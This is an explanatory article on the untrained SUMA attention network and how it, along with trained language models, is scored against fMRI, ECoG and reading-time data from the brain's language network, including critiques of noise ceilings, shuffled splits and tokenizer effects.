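# Martin Schrimpf and colleagues on untrained attention networks as models of the brain's language network

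## How language models are scored against the brain, and why untrained models were a puzzle

When a person reads a sentence, certain regions of the brain become active. A language model processing the same sentence produces its own activity, long lists of numbers that can be used to predict part of the brain activity. In *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) reported that this works even with SUMA, a very small network not trained on any text. SUMA matched or beat large trained models on most of the recordings they tried, which they took as a sign that the brain's language system may be simpler than people had thought.

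Martin Schrimpf, one of the paper's two senior authors, works at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. He started Brain-Score, an open platform for comparing models with brain recordings, as a doctoral project at MIT, according to MIT Quest's *Brain-Score*. Researchers in this field call a model's resemblance to brain data "alignment". This use of the word is unrelated to the effort to make AI systems follow human values.

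### The language network

The language network is a set of frontal and temporal areas, mostly on the left, that respond to both written and spoken language. They respond only weakly to non-words, and much more strongly to language than to music or arithmetic. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) also point to patients with damage confined to these areas, who lose language but keep mathematics, general reasoning and the ability to work out what other people are thinking.

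The location of the language areas varies slightly from person to person, so averaging scans voxel by voxel (a voxel is the small cube of tissue behind one point in a scan) blurs them, as *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* discusses. The usual remedy is to find the network separately in each person with a short test called a localizer. The participant reads sentences in some blocks and lists of pronounceable non-words in others. In the version that *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* describes, one sentence is "Nobody could have predicted the earthquake in this part of the country", and one non-word list begins "U bizby acworrily midaral mape". Each item has twelve words or non-words, shown one at a time for 450 milliseconds each. Based on the timings in *The Extended Language Network*, two runs take about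 twelve minutes. Both conditions involve looking at letters and sounding out strings, so subtracting the non-word response from the sentence response removes that shared activity and leaves activity related to retrieving words, building syntax and combining meanings. For the fMRI recordings that matter most below, the researchers kept the tenth of voxels with the largest difference, within areas where many people show the same contrast.

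In 2024 AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the same localizer test to language models. They presented sentences and equally long strings of non-words to each model, recorded its units (a unit is one number in the model's internal state), and kept the 4,096 units that most reliably responded more to sentences than to non-words. LLaMA-2-7B, a trained model from Meta, has 524,288 candidate units. Earlier work, including *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), had instead used whichever layer of the model scored best against the brain. The localizer selects units without using the brain data that the model is scored against, and it selects the same number of units from every model.

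### From activity to a score

The scoring itself is a regression. The researchers run the text that people read or heard in the scanner through the model. For each sentence *s* (or word, or two-second stretch of a story) they then have a list of unit values *x*₁(*s*), …, *x*ₙ(*s*), and for each voxel or electrode one measured response *y*(*s*). They look for weights that turn the first into the second:

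ŷ(*s*) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁(*s*) + *w*₂*x*₂(*s*) + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ(*s*)

Each brain site gets its own set of weights. With 4,096 units and a few hundred sentences, many sets of weights will reproduce the training data exactly, but most of them are useless on a new sentence. Ridge regression deals with this by minimising the squared error plus a penalty, λ(*w*₁² + … + *w*ₙ²), which keeps the weights small.

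The researchers then use the regression to predict the response to each sentence left out of the fitting, and compute the Pearson correlation between predicted and real responses. AlKhamissi and colleagues repeat this over ten divisions of the data and average the results. This average, called linear predictivity, is the main score used below.

Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. To estimate the highest correlation a model could reach, the researchers predict one participant's responses from everyone else's, then extrapolate to an infinitely large group of other people. This estimate is called the cross-subject consistency, or noise ceiling. The normalized score is the model's correlation, with negative values set to zero, divided by this ceiling.

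In an invented example with one voxel and a model of two units, fitting to the training sentences gave weights of 2 and −1, with *b* = 0. On four held-out sentences the units take the values (1, 1), (2, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 2), so the predictions are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The voxel's actual responses are 3, 2, 1 and 4, which have a correlation of 0.2 with the predictions. If other people's responses predict this person's with a correlation of 0.25, the normalized score is 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8.

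A score of 0.8 on the voxel corresponds to a correlation of 0.2, which means that the predictions capture only 4% of the variation in its responses. Similarly, Schrimpf and colleagues put the ceiling of their most reliable recording at 0.32, so a model that scores 100% on it captures only about a tenth of the variation in what the scanner measured. Most of the rest may well be noise, but the ceiling is only an estimate, and the best models routinely exceed it. AlKhamissi and colleagues think the ceiling is too low because it comes from predicting one noisy recording from other noisy recordings, while a model's activity has no such noise.

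Two other measures don't use fitted weights. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) makes one table for the model and one for the brain, each showing how similar the responses to each pair of stimuli are, then centres the tables and measures their overlap. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead tabulates the distances between responses and correlates the two tables. The group tried both measures but set them aside, mainly because random strings of tokens sometimes scored as well as the real sentences.

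### The five recordings

Each recording is named after the study that collected it. Four were made with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, and the fifth with electrocorticography (ECoG), in which electrodes touch the brain. The consistency values come from AlKhamissi and colleagues.

| Recording | Method | People | Text | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | fMRI, reading | 9 and 6 (two experiments) | 384 and 243 sentences in short passages | 0.34 and 0.28 |
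| Blank2014 | fMRI, listening | 5 | 8 stories of about 5 minutes | 0.16 |
| Fedorenko2016 | ECoG, reading | 5 | 52 sentences of 8 words | 0.20 |
| Tuckute2024 | fMRI, reading | 5 | 1,000 sentences of 6 words | 0.56 |
| Wehbe2014 | fMRI, reading | 8 | a *Harry Potter* chapter, about 5,000 words | 0.21 |

The datasets differ in resolution as much as in size. Pereira2018 has one scan per sentence, averaged over three readings. Fedorenko2016 has a value for every word at each of 97 electrodes. Blank2014 has a scan every two seconds, but only twelve regions per person, each an average over many voxels. Tuckute2024 averages the most, reducing the whole network across all five people to a single number per sentence, which probably explains its high consistency. Wehbe2014 had no localizer, so the group used the atlas in Lipkin and colleagues (2022), *Probabilistic atlas for the language network*,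 built from 806 people, to select the voxels most likely to belong to the network.

### Which sentences to hold out

A model's score on unseen sentences depends on how researchers choose those sentences. In a shuffled split, they assign individual sentences to training or test at random. In a held-out-passage split, they reserve whole passages, stories or topics for the test.

The difference matters because the signals are slow. Blood oxygen takes seconds to rise after a stimulus and longer to settle. Activity unrelated to the text, such as that caused by drowsiness, can last through an entire passage. Successive scans are therefore similar regardless of the sentences. Blank2014, with scans every two seconds, is more susceptible to this than Pereira2018, with scans about eight seconds apart. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024)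 explain how this similarity produces a high score under a shuffled split. If any features are similar within a passage and different between passages, the regression can learn a passage's typical brain state from some of its sentences and apply it to the others, without any linguistic information.

When each passage has four sentences and a random fifth of all sentences is held out for testing, about 99% of test sentences have at least one other sentence from the same passage in the training set. Language models' scores can easily benefit from this overlap, because researchers usually feed in the earlier sentences of a passage along with the current one, so neighbouring sentences share much of their input. Feghhi and colleagues note that the 2021 study used shuffled splits.

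### What an untrained model contains

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. The usual method, byte pair encoding (BPE), keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones into several tokens. The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

Up to this point each token has been processed separately. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, combine information from different tokens through attention. The model multiplies each token's vector by weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens that token can draw on, turns the results into proportions that add up to 1, and uses these to take a weighted average of the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, and *d* for the length of a key, the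 formula is softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*. Multihead attention does this many times in parallel with different weight matrices.

If all the comparisons are equal, attention is a plain average. Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing*, imposed this on BERT, a trained model, by setting the query and key matrices to zero in one layer at a time. Deep layers other than the last then predicted brain activity less well, but to the researchers' surprise, shallow layers predicted it better for stretches of text up to 25 words.

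Training adjusts all these weights and the token vectors until the model is good at predicting missing or upcoming words. Before training, the weights and vectors are random numbers, so the vector for "dog" is no closer to the one for "puppy" than to the one for "tax", and the model contains no information about grammar or meaning. It still preserves which tokens occurred and, depending on the design, how many there were and in what order, all mixed together by random attention. "Untrained" refers only to the network, and the regression onto the brain data is still trained as usual.

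### The 2021 result

Schrimpf and colleagues scored 43 models, from simple lists of word vectors through recurrent networks to transformers, on Pereira2018, Fedorenko2016 and Blank2014. The best, GPT2-xl, came close to the ceiling on the first two and reached 32% of it on the third. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to have higher brain scores (*r* = 0.44), while performance on other language tasks, such as judging grammaticality, was unrelated to brain scores. Their main conclusion was that the brain's language system is also geared to prediction.

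They then scored the same 43 models with random weights. Untrained GPT2-xl averaged about 51% of the ceiling across the three recordings, although untrained models should have scored badly if the ability to predict the next word fully explained the scores. Training raised scores by 53% on average. It helped most on Pereira2018, but on the other two recordings it left some models' scores unchanged and lowered others. Across models, untrained and trained scores had a correlation of 0.74. The group later wrote in EPFL's *New preprint* (2024) that this was a surprise.

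To test whether a regression could score well with any sufficiently long list of random numbers, the team gave each word a fixed random vector as large as GPT2-xl's, with no mixing between words. This scored below 15% on average. They also found little overlap in wording between training and test sentences, and the untrained models still did well on a representational-similarity measure that involves no fitting. So neither size alone nor the regression explains the result. But unlike an untrained transformer's output, a fixed vector per word carries no trace of the surrounding words or of position, and the control doesn't show which of these differences matters for the score. The similarity measure also doesn't rule out an effect of slow signals, because neighbouring sentences can look alike in both the model and the brain data.

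Schrimpf and colleagues interpreted the result by comparing a model's architecture to evolution and its training to learning, which each account for part of the brain's language network. On this view, the human cortex may start out with enough structure to make language quick to acquire, and engineers who try out designs and keep the best are doing something like "selective breeding with genetic modification". They conceded that, because engineers keep the designs that model language well, even an untrained transformer is the product of selection for prediction.

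They were more tentative about the mechanism. They suggested that an untrained transformer might compute a kind of smoothed average of word vectors over several spans of text at once, and that this average might capture the gist of a passage. Part of this explanation fits poorly with random weights, because it assumes word vectors that carry meaning and syntax, and an untrained model's vectors carry neither. They proposed testing the idea by building models that only average word vectors over different spans and comparing them with untrained transformers and with the brain. An experiment much like that one led to SUMA three years later.

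## What the SUMA network is and how well it predicts brain activity

To find out which parts of an untrained transformer account for its brain score, AlKhamissi and colleagues started with bare token vectors, added the components of a LLaMA transformer block one at a time, and scored each version on Pereira2018, Blank2014 and Fedorenko2016. They repeated each test with five different sets of random weights. The differences in score came mostly from how the text was cut into tokens and how the tokens' vectors were combined. The team kept the components that helped and called the result SUMA, for "shallow untrained multihead attention".

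Because a network with no knowledge of grammar or meaning predicts the language network's activity this well, Schrimpf and colleagues suggest that the language network may be doing something fairly generic. It may turn incoming words into a rich set of features, which other systems, shaped by experience, then use to produce language. EPFL's announcement of the paper calls the language system a "generic feature encoder" and invites anyone who disagrees to try breaking the model.

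### How SUMA processes a text

SUMA uses LLaMA's BPE tokenizer, which has a default vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *LLaMA* documentation. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector of 4,096 random numbers. The first operation, layer normalisation, rescales each vector so that its entries have a typical size of 1.

Next comes attention, with 512 heads that each work with 8 numbers per token (512 × 8 = 4,096). A standard LLaMA model of the same width has 32 heads with 128 numbers each. Three random matrices produce the queries, keys and values. In each head, the weight that the last token of the text gives to token *i* is

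*a*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√8) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√8)

where *q* is the last token's query, *k*ᵢ is the key of token *i*, and the sum runs over all tokens in the text. The head's output is the average of the values with these weights. A further random matrix then mixes the outputs of all 512 heads into a new vector of 4,096 numbers. The other tokens go through the same steps, except that each can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

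In the network's last step, the result goes through the same normalisation and weights a second time, which the authors call a simple form of recurrence. The network's four matrices hold about 67 million random numbers, and applying them twice takes about 268 million multiplications and additions per token, which matches the paper's figure for SUMA. LLaMA-2-7B needs 12,950 million, but the smallest GPT-2 needs only 170 million.

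The team records activity at the last token, the only one that draws on the entire text, and uses the localizer to choose 4,096 language-selective units. Most of these units are in the last layers of trained LLaMA-2-7B and GPT2-XL, but in the untrained versions they are scattered across the network with little apparent structure, as one would expect when no layer has learned anything.

SUMA has no positional encoding, the extra signal most transformers use to mark each token's place in the text. On the first pass, shuffling the earlier tokens would not change the last token's result. Word order affects it only on the second pass, because by then each token's vector includes a mixture of the tokens before it.

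### What random attention computes

A rough calculation, which is not from the paper, estimates how much the comparisons between queries and keys vary in untrained attention. AlKhamissi and colleagues started their untrained versions of existing models from the library's default settings, and the default standard deviation of LLaMA's weights in Hugging Face is 0.02. Suppose SUMA's weights have the same spread. Each number in a query or key is then a sum of 4,096 products of a normalised entry (standard deviation about 1) and a weight (0.02), so its variance is 4,096 × 0.02² ≈ 1.64. Comparing a query with an unrelated key adds up eight products, each with a variance of 1.64². Dividing the sum by √8 brings its variance back to 1.64², so the comparisons have a standard deviation of about 1.6.

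That is enough to make the averages uneven. If three tokens have comparisons of 1.6, 0 and −1.6, their exponentials are about 4.95, 1 and 0.20, and the head gives them weights of about 80%, 16% and 3%. Another head, with different random weights, might give 80% to the third token instead. Neither weighting has anything to do with language. The output combines hundreds of different, arbitrary averages of the same tokens.

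If the weights were much smaller, the comparisons would all be close to zero and every head would compute nearly the same plain average, while with much larger weights each head would attend almost entirely to one token. When AlKhamissi and colleagues varied the spread of the initial weights in untrained models in 2025, the default of 0.02 gave the highest brain scores. An untrained model's score therefore depends partly on a setting that engineers presumably chose because it makes training go well.

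The calculation also suggests that, because the token vectors are random, two texts produce similar activity mainly when they share tokens. The regression can learn that texts containing certain tokens tend to go with certain responses, but what it learns about one word does not carry over to words with similar meanings.

### Which components matter

The last token's vector alone scored close to zero. Adding an MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of a transformer block that processes each token separately, made little difference. This is unsurprising because many written sentences end in a full stop, so they all have the same last-token vector.

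Attention raised the score above that of the trained models. But a plain average of the token vectors scored nearly as well, so most of the gain comes from combining the tokens rather than from attention in particular. This roughly matches the guess in the 2021 paper, except that the averaged vectors carry no meaning. Adding more attention heads raised the score considerably, though in a version of the test that also included CKA and RSA, the gain levelled off at around 512 heads.

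Two passes worked best. The authors don't explain why further passes stopped helping. One possible reason is that repeated mixing may eventually erase differences between the tokens' vectors that were useful to the regression. *Mind the Gap*, a mathematical study of random attention layers, discusses how tokens' vectors converge on a single vector as layers accumulate.

The team left out positional encoding and an MLP because neither improved on attention with normalisation. These results are not very firm, since a full transformer block without positional encoding scored slightly higher than SUMA's design when all three measures were included, and positional encoding did help in the group's stricter 2025 tests.

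The team also varied the number of units that the localizer selects in the smallest GPT-2. The trained version's linear predictivity rose noticeably between 32 and 4,096 units, while the untrained version's stayed about the same. A few dozen units therefore seem to be enough to capture what the regression uses from the untrained model.

### The tokenizer has learned from text

BPE tokens gave higher scores than whole-word tokens. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to word frequency. The number of pieces BPE splits a word into reflects how common the word is, and people are also sensitive to word frequency, for example in how long their eyes rest on a word. Two other effects of BPE could also explain the higher scores. It can give related words a shared piece, so that "accordion" and "accordions" overlap instead of having two unrelated random vectors, and it changes how many tokens a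 sentence has. Comparing the two tokenizers doesn't separate these effects.

Whichever explanation is right, a BPE vocabulary is built from text. Engineers start with single characters (or bytes), count which neighbouring pairs occur most often in a large collection of text, merge the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeat until the vocabulary is full. The resulting tokens reflect which strings of letters are common in the language. SUMA's weights and token vectors are random, but its list of tokens is not, so SUMA is not entirely untrained. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) includes the "learned tokenizer" among the things a random transformer has before training, and therefore judges trained models by how much they gain over random ones with the same tokenizer.

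### Scores on the five recordings

The table gives the linear predictivity AlKhamissi and colleagues reported in 2024. Where there are two numbers, the first is for the trained model and the second for the same model with random weights. The last column divides SUMA's scores by the cross-subject consistency. Pereira2018 has a range there because its two experiments have different consistency values.

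| Recording | GPT2-Small | GPT2-Medium | GPT2-Large | GPT2-XL | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B | SUMA (untrained) | SUMA ÷ consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | 0.38 / 0.16 | 0.38 / 0.16 | 0.39 / 0.16 | 0.34 / 0.15 | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.41 / 0.28 | 0.43 | 1.3–1.5 |
| Blank2014 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.24 | 0.04 / 0.14 | 0.44 | 2.7 |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.29 / 0.26 | 0.30 / 0.25 | 0.27 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.34 | 0.26 / 0.32 | 0.34 | 1.7 |
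| Tuckute2024 | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.37 / 0.19 | 0.32 / 0.21 | 0.34 / 0.23 | 0.34 / 0.13 | 0.34 / 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Wehbe2014 | 0.11 / 0.05 | 0.11 / 0.05 | 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.02 / 0.15 | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.21 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.23 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.14 | 0.23 / 0.14 | 0.21 / 0.15 | 0.18 / 0.24 | 0.22 / 0.20 | 0.32 | |

SUMA's average of 0.32 is well above the best trained model's 0.25. Most of that lead comes from Blank2014, where SUMA scores more than four times as high as any trained model. Without Blank2014, SUMA and trained GPT2-Medium both average 0.29, which is still remarkable for a network with random weights.

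The first three recordings also favour SUMA because the team used them to choose its number of heads, number of passes and components, so its scores on them are partly the result of selection. The team kept Tuckute2024 and Wehbe2014 aside until the design was final, which makes them a fairer comparison, and the results on them are split. On Wehbe2014, the *Harry Potter* chapter, SUMA scores 0.21 and the best trained models score 0.11. On Tuckute2024, SUMA scores 0.19, far below the trained models' 0.29 to 0.37 and no better than GPT-2 with random weights.

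The two held-out recordings differ in ways that may explain this. The people in Wehbe2014 read continuous text for 45 minutes, while those in Tuckute2024 read unrelated sentences in random order. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that averaging the Tuckute2024 responses across people minimises the influence of context and of slow changes in the signal. SUMA may do well only where slow signals can help it. Predicting responses to a varied set of single sentences may also depend more on word meaning, about which SUMA has no information. Both explanations could be true, and either would count against SUMA as a model of how people understand sentences.

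### Scores above the ceiling

SUMA scores above the estimated ceiling on all three design recordings, and on Blank2014 its score is 2.7 times the ceiling. These comparisons assume that the table reports raw correlations. It almost certainly does, because AlKhamissi and colleagues say that the best models in it routinely surpass the ceiling. A normalized score would have to exceed 1 to do that, and none in the table exceeds 0.44. Pereira2018 is less certain, because an appendix describes its results as normalized. But trained GPT2-XL scores 0.34 on that recording, which is about the ceiling if the score is raw and only a third of the ceiling if it is normalized. The same model came close to the ceiling on Pereira2018 in 2021, which suggests that the score is raw.

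The ceiling measures what different people's responses have in common. If a model exceeds it, either the ceiling estimate is too low or the model predicts something in one person's recording that the other people's recordings don't contain. The authors think noise makes the estimate too low.

We can estimate how much noise could explain. Suppose that everyone's recording consists of the same signal plus independent noise of equal size. If two people's recordings have a correlation of 0.16, a noiseless copy of the signal would have a correlation of √0.16 = 0.40 with either of them. This limit is generous, because the researchers predict from several other people's recordings, which already removes some of the noise. The same correction raises the ceiling to about 0.45 on Fedorenko2016 and above 0.5 on Pereira2018, so noise could explain SUMA's scores there. On Blank2014, however, SUMA's 0.44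 is above even the generous limit of 0.40. The consistency estimate may be too low for other reasons, such as a poor fit between people, but SUMA may well be predicting something that the listeners don't share.

Slow drift in each person's signal is an obvious candidate explanation, and the team's input for Blank2014 would make drift easy to predict. For each two-second scan, they gave the model the text from the last 32 scans, so successive inputs share about 97% of their text. An average over all those tokens changes slowly, as drift does. The trained models received the same input and scored between 0.01 and 0.10, perhaps because training makes activity at the last token depend more on the most recent words.

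### The conference abstract and the paper's status

AlKhamissi, Bosselut and Schrimpf described an earlier version of the model in *A Simple Untrained Recurrent Attention Architecture Aligns to the Human Language Network* (2024), a short conference abstract. That version was a full transformer block, including the MLP, applied once for every eight tokens of text, so a 200-token passage would go through it 25 times. They credited this repetition with large gains on Blank2014 in particular and called the model's overall alignment "near-perfect". In the SUMA paper, two passes were enough, and the adaptive variant the team tried made only one pass per 256 tokens.

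The abstract also makes a stronger claim about training, reporting no significant difference between GPT-2 models and LLaMA-2-7B and their untrained counterparts (*p* = 0.33). A non-significant difference doesn't show that two groups are equal, and this one came from an average over three recordings and three measures (linear predictivity, CKA and RSA). The group soon stopped using CKA and RSA. On linear predictivity alone, as the table shows, every trained GPT-2 scored more than twice as high on Pereira2018 as its untrained counterpart. The group's poster at the conference on 9 August 2024 had the SUMA paper's title and results instead of the abstract's.

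AlKhamissi and colleagues posted the full SUMA paper as a preprint on 21 June 2024. It does not seem to have appeared in a journal or in conference proceedings, and Parra still cited it as a preprint in November 2026. The group's 2025 follow-up, *From Language to Cognition*, appeared in the proceedings of EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing.

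## Other tests of the untrained network: response patterns, text prediction and reading times

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested SUMA without regression onto brain data. They checked whether it responds to different kinds of word strings the way the language network does. They also trained a text predictor on top of it and compared the predictions with the time people take to read each word.

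### Responses to real and invented words

To separate the effect of familiar words from that of sentence structure, neuroscientists use four kinds of word strings. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, give these examples:

| Condition | Example | Real content words | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | "The speech that the politician prepared was too long for the meeting" | yes | yes |
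| Scrambled words | "in because new robbery soon every angry directions Tracy morning" | yes | no |
| Sentences of invented words | "After the bonter melivered the perlen he messed to weer on colmition" | no | yes |
| Scrambled invented words | "was during cusarist fick prell pront the pome villpa and wornetist she" | no | no |

The sentences of invented words keep their function words and many of their word endings, so a reader can tell that someone "melivered" something, but not what the verb means.

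The simpler of the two tests compares average responses. The language network responds most to sentences and least to scrambled invented words, with the other two conditions in between. SUMA's localized units reproduce this pattern. The match disappears if the team picks the same number of units at random or replaces BPE with whole-word tokens.

Part of the match follows from how the team chose the units. Units picked by the localizer should have responses to sentences that are among the strongest and responses to non-words that are among the weakest. But the team tested them on different sentences and non-words, so the preference carries over to new examples, which still needs explaining in a network with random weights.

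The likely explanation is BPE, which keeps "speech" whole but builds "bonter" from shorter pieces. The same pieces turn up in many invented words, so a unit that happens to respond weakly to them will also respond weakly to new invented words. If every word were a single token with its own random vector, nothing in an untrained network would mark "speech" as English and "bonter" as invented.

Splitting also makes strings of invented words longer in tokens. In the 2025 study the group therefore cut every localizer item to at most 12 tokens, and the 2024 paper also describes its localizer items as equal in length. With length equalized, the two conditions still contain different tokens, and the invented words presumably include more fragments that are rare in ordinary text. The 2024 paper reports no version of the test that matches the conditions for token frequency.

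The tokenizer can therefore explain why SUMA responds differently to real and invented words, but not so easily why it responds more to sentences than to scrambled words. Word order influences SUMA only weakly, through its second pass. The choice of words may also contribute. In the examples above, the sentence contains "the" three times and the scrambled string doesn't contain it at all, so a unit could respond to that difference regardless of word order. Scrambling each sentence separately would rule this out, because both conditions would then contain exactly the same words.

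Trained GPT2-XL shows the brain's response profile with as few as 16 localized units, while untrained GPT2-XL needs a large number. This suggests that each untrained unit has only a weak preference, which becomes visible when the team averages over many units.

The other test compares patterns across units. The researchers split the sentences into two halves and correlate the units' responses to one half with their responses to the other. They then correlate responses to sentences with responses to sentences of invented words. If these correlations are 0.6 and 0.4, a standard adjustment called Fisher's transformation converts them to 0.69 and 0.42. The difference of 0.27 measures sensitivity to word content, since both kinds of sentence have the same structure. The same comparison between sentences and scrambled words measures sensitivity to syntax.

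Differences in word content affect the brain's language regions more than differences in syntax do. SUMA shows the same result, but again only with BPE. This is weak evidence that SUMA resembles the brain, because a model that ignored word order would also be more sensitive to words than to syntax. In trained GPT2-XL, randomly chosen units gave a similar result to localized ones, so the pattern test doesn't distinguish language-selective units there either.

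### Switching off the selected units in trained models

There is better evidence that the localizer finds something important in trained models. In the 2025 study, AlKhamissi and colleagues applied it to ten of them, set the selected units to zero and tested the models on three language benchmarks. Switching off the top 1% of units lowered the average score from 73% to 45%, while switching off the same number of random units lowered it only to 71%. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" with its language units switched off, but gave the usual ending about the lazy dog with random units switched off instead. The effect varied a lot between models. Switching off the top 0.125% of units lowered Gemma-2B's score by 24 points and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's by less than two.

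In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle object that setting units to zero can push a model into states it never normally enters, so a drop in performance doesn't show what the units were for. They also note that a few units in language models have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and that even rounding these values can ruin a model's performance. A localizer based on differences in activity might simply pick out such units.

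The second objection seems weaker than the first. The localizer ranks units by a *t*-value, which divides the difference between conditions by the unit's own variability, so multiplying all of a unit's values by 20 does not change its rank. But the selected units may still include some outliers, which random controls would rarely contain. A control group of units with equally large values would help settle this.

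Hanna and colleagues instead looked for the smallest set of connections that lets a model perform a given task. The sets for different grammar and word-meaning tasks had a median overlap of only 15%, compared with 11% between those sets and the sets for reasoning or knowledge tasks. But a set found for one grammar or word-meaning task tended to work better on other such tasks than on reasoning or knowledge tasks, which suggests that grammar and word-meaning tasks share some mechanisms.

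None of this applies to SUMA, because an untrained network has no language ability to damage. Switching off its localized units therefore can't show whether they matter for language.

### Predicting text on top of SUMA

SUMA can't produce language by itself, so in 2024 AlKhamissi and colleagues attached a decoder that learns to predict the next token. The decoder consisted of one or two trainable LLaMA blocks and an output layer. SUMA stayed frozen and made one pass instead of two. The decoder received the output of either SUMA's final layer or its 4,096 localized units. In the baselines, the same decoder received the random token vectors directly.

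The team trained all six models for five passes through WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million words. They measured perplexity (lower is better). A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The last column of the table gives the reading-time scores discussed below.

| Model | Input to the decoder | Perplexity | Correlation with reading times |
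|---|---|---|---|
| One block | random token vectors (baseline) | 60.26 | 0.446 |
| One block | SUMA, final layer | 30.48 | 0.452 |
| One block | SUMA, localized units | 22.17 | 0.451 |
| Two blocks | random token vectors (baseline) | 20.22 | 0.442 |
| Two blocks | SUMA, final layer | 20.81 | 0.449 |
| Two blocks | SUMA, localized units | 16.51 | 0.453 |
| GPT2-Small | trained model | 37.50 | 0.367 |
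| GPT2-Medium | trained model | 26.37 | 0.350 |
| GPT2-Large | trained model | 22.05 | 0.331 |
| GPT2-XL | trained model | 17.48 | 0.318 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | trained model | 12.33 | 0.243 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | trained model | 16.29 | 0.221 |

SUMA makes a very large difference to models with a single block. One block has only one attention step of its own, and SUMA adds a second one, which is random. The training setup may explain part of the gap, because the one-block models had a learning rate ten times that of the two-block models, which may have worked poorly for the baseline.

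When the decoder has two blocks, using SUMA's final layer gives slightly worse perplexity than using no SUMA at all (20.81 against 20.22), so random attention stops helping once the decoder has two attention steps of its own. The localized units still lower perplexity to 16.51, and the localized versions also learned faster early in training.

It's less clear that language selectivity is the reason. The localizer can choose units from several stages of SUMA, including the stage before attention. The decoder may then receive the current token's vector as well as the mixture of tokens, whereas in the final layer that token is only part of the mixture. Picking 4,096 units at random from the same stages would show whether selectivity adds anything, but the paper doesn't report this test.

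The comparison with GPT-2 is also less impressive than it looks. GPT-2 uses a different tokenizer, which changes what perplexity measures. Its training data also contained no Wikipedia articles, as Riccio and Maturo (2026) note in *The Depth of a Prediction*, while the SUMA models were trained on the same corpus that supplied the test.

### Reading times

Readers tend to slow down at words they don't expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives it in context. If surprisal rises and falls with reading time, the model tends to give lower probabilities to the words that readers expect less.

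AlKhamissi and colleagues used reading times from about 180 people, who read up to ten stories one word at a time, pressing a key to see the next word. The stories come from the same collection as those in Blank2014. The score is the correlation between each word's surprisal, summed over its tokens, and its average reading time.

The models with localized SUMA units scored 0.451 and 0.453, which Schrimpf and colleagues call a new state of the art, while the trained GPT-2 models scored between 0.318 and 0.367. The baselines without SUMA already scored 0.446 and 0.442. The best SUMA model leads GPT2-Small by 0.086 and its corresponding baseline leads by 0.075, so nearly nine tenths of the advantage does not come from SUMA. The one-block baseline predicts text far worse than any other model in the table, yet it scores higher than every GPT-2 model on this test.

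Reading researchers already knew why the large models do badly, and AlKhamissi and colleagues cite some of this work. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) examined the problem in detail. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) found that most models fit reading times best after about two billion tokens of training and then get worse. Five passes through WikiText-103 are about half a billion words, so the small models probably stopped training before their fit began to worsen.

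Large models may predict words too well to match human reading times. According to *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), they predict rare words more accurately than people do, and so underestimate how long people spend on them. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading speed depends mostly on simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the previous one. In their eye-tracking data, the closer a model's surprisals were to these word-pair statistics, the better they matched reading times. For the time readers first spend on a word, the correlation between the two was about 0.97 or higher across three families of models.

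A plain correlation favours such models further, because long and rare words take longer to read and tend to have high surprisal. Studies of reading usually control for this. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) used the same reading times and measured how much surprisal adds to a regression that already includes the length and frequency of the current word and the two before it. AlKhamissi and colleagues report no such test, so it's unclear whether SUMA's gain of about 0.01 would remain after these controls.

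Untrained models have raised the same puzzle in reading research. Riccio and Maturo describe work by Lin and colleagues that used a model's internal activity, rather than its surprisal, to predict reading times. Untrained networks of the same size reproduced much of the fit, and larger models did better largely because they had more numbers to predict with.

### The generic encoder and the learned decoder

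AlKhamissi and colleagues think these results support their view that the language network is a generic encoder that feeds a learned decoder elsewhere in the brain. They suggest that the encoder's structure may restrict the features to a form that is easier to generalise from, and that language may have a hierarchy of stages, as vision and speech do.

The best support in these experiments is the drop in perplexity with localized units, although the missing control is still needed to confirm it. The drop shows that a learned decoder can make good use of fixed random features. The team compared the decoder only with reading times, not with activity in any brain region, so the result doesn't establish that the brain divides the work in this way. The reading times add little support, since the decoder predicts them about as well without the encoder.

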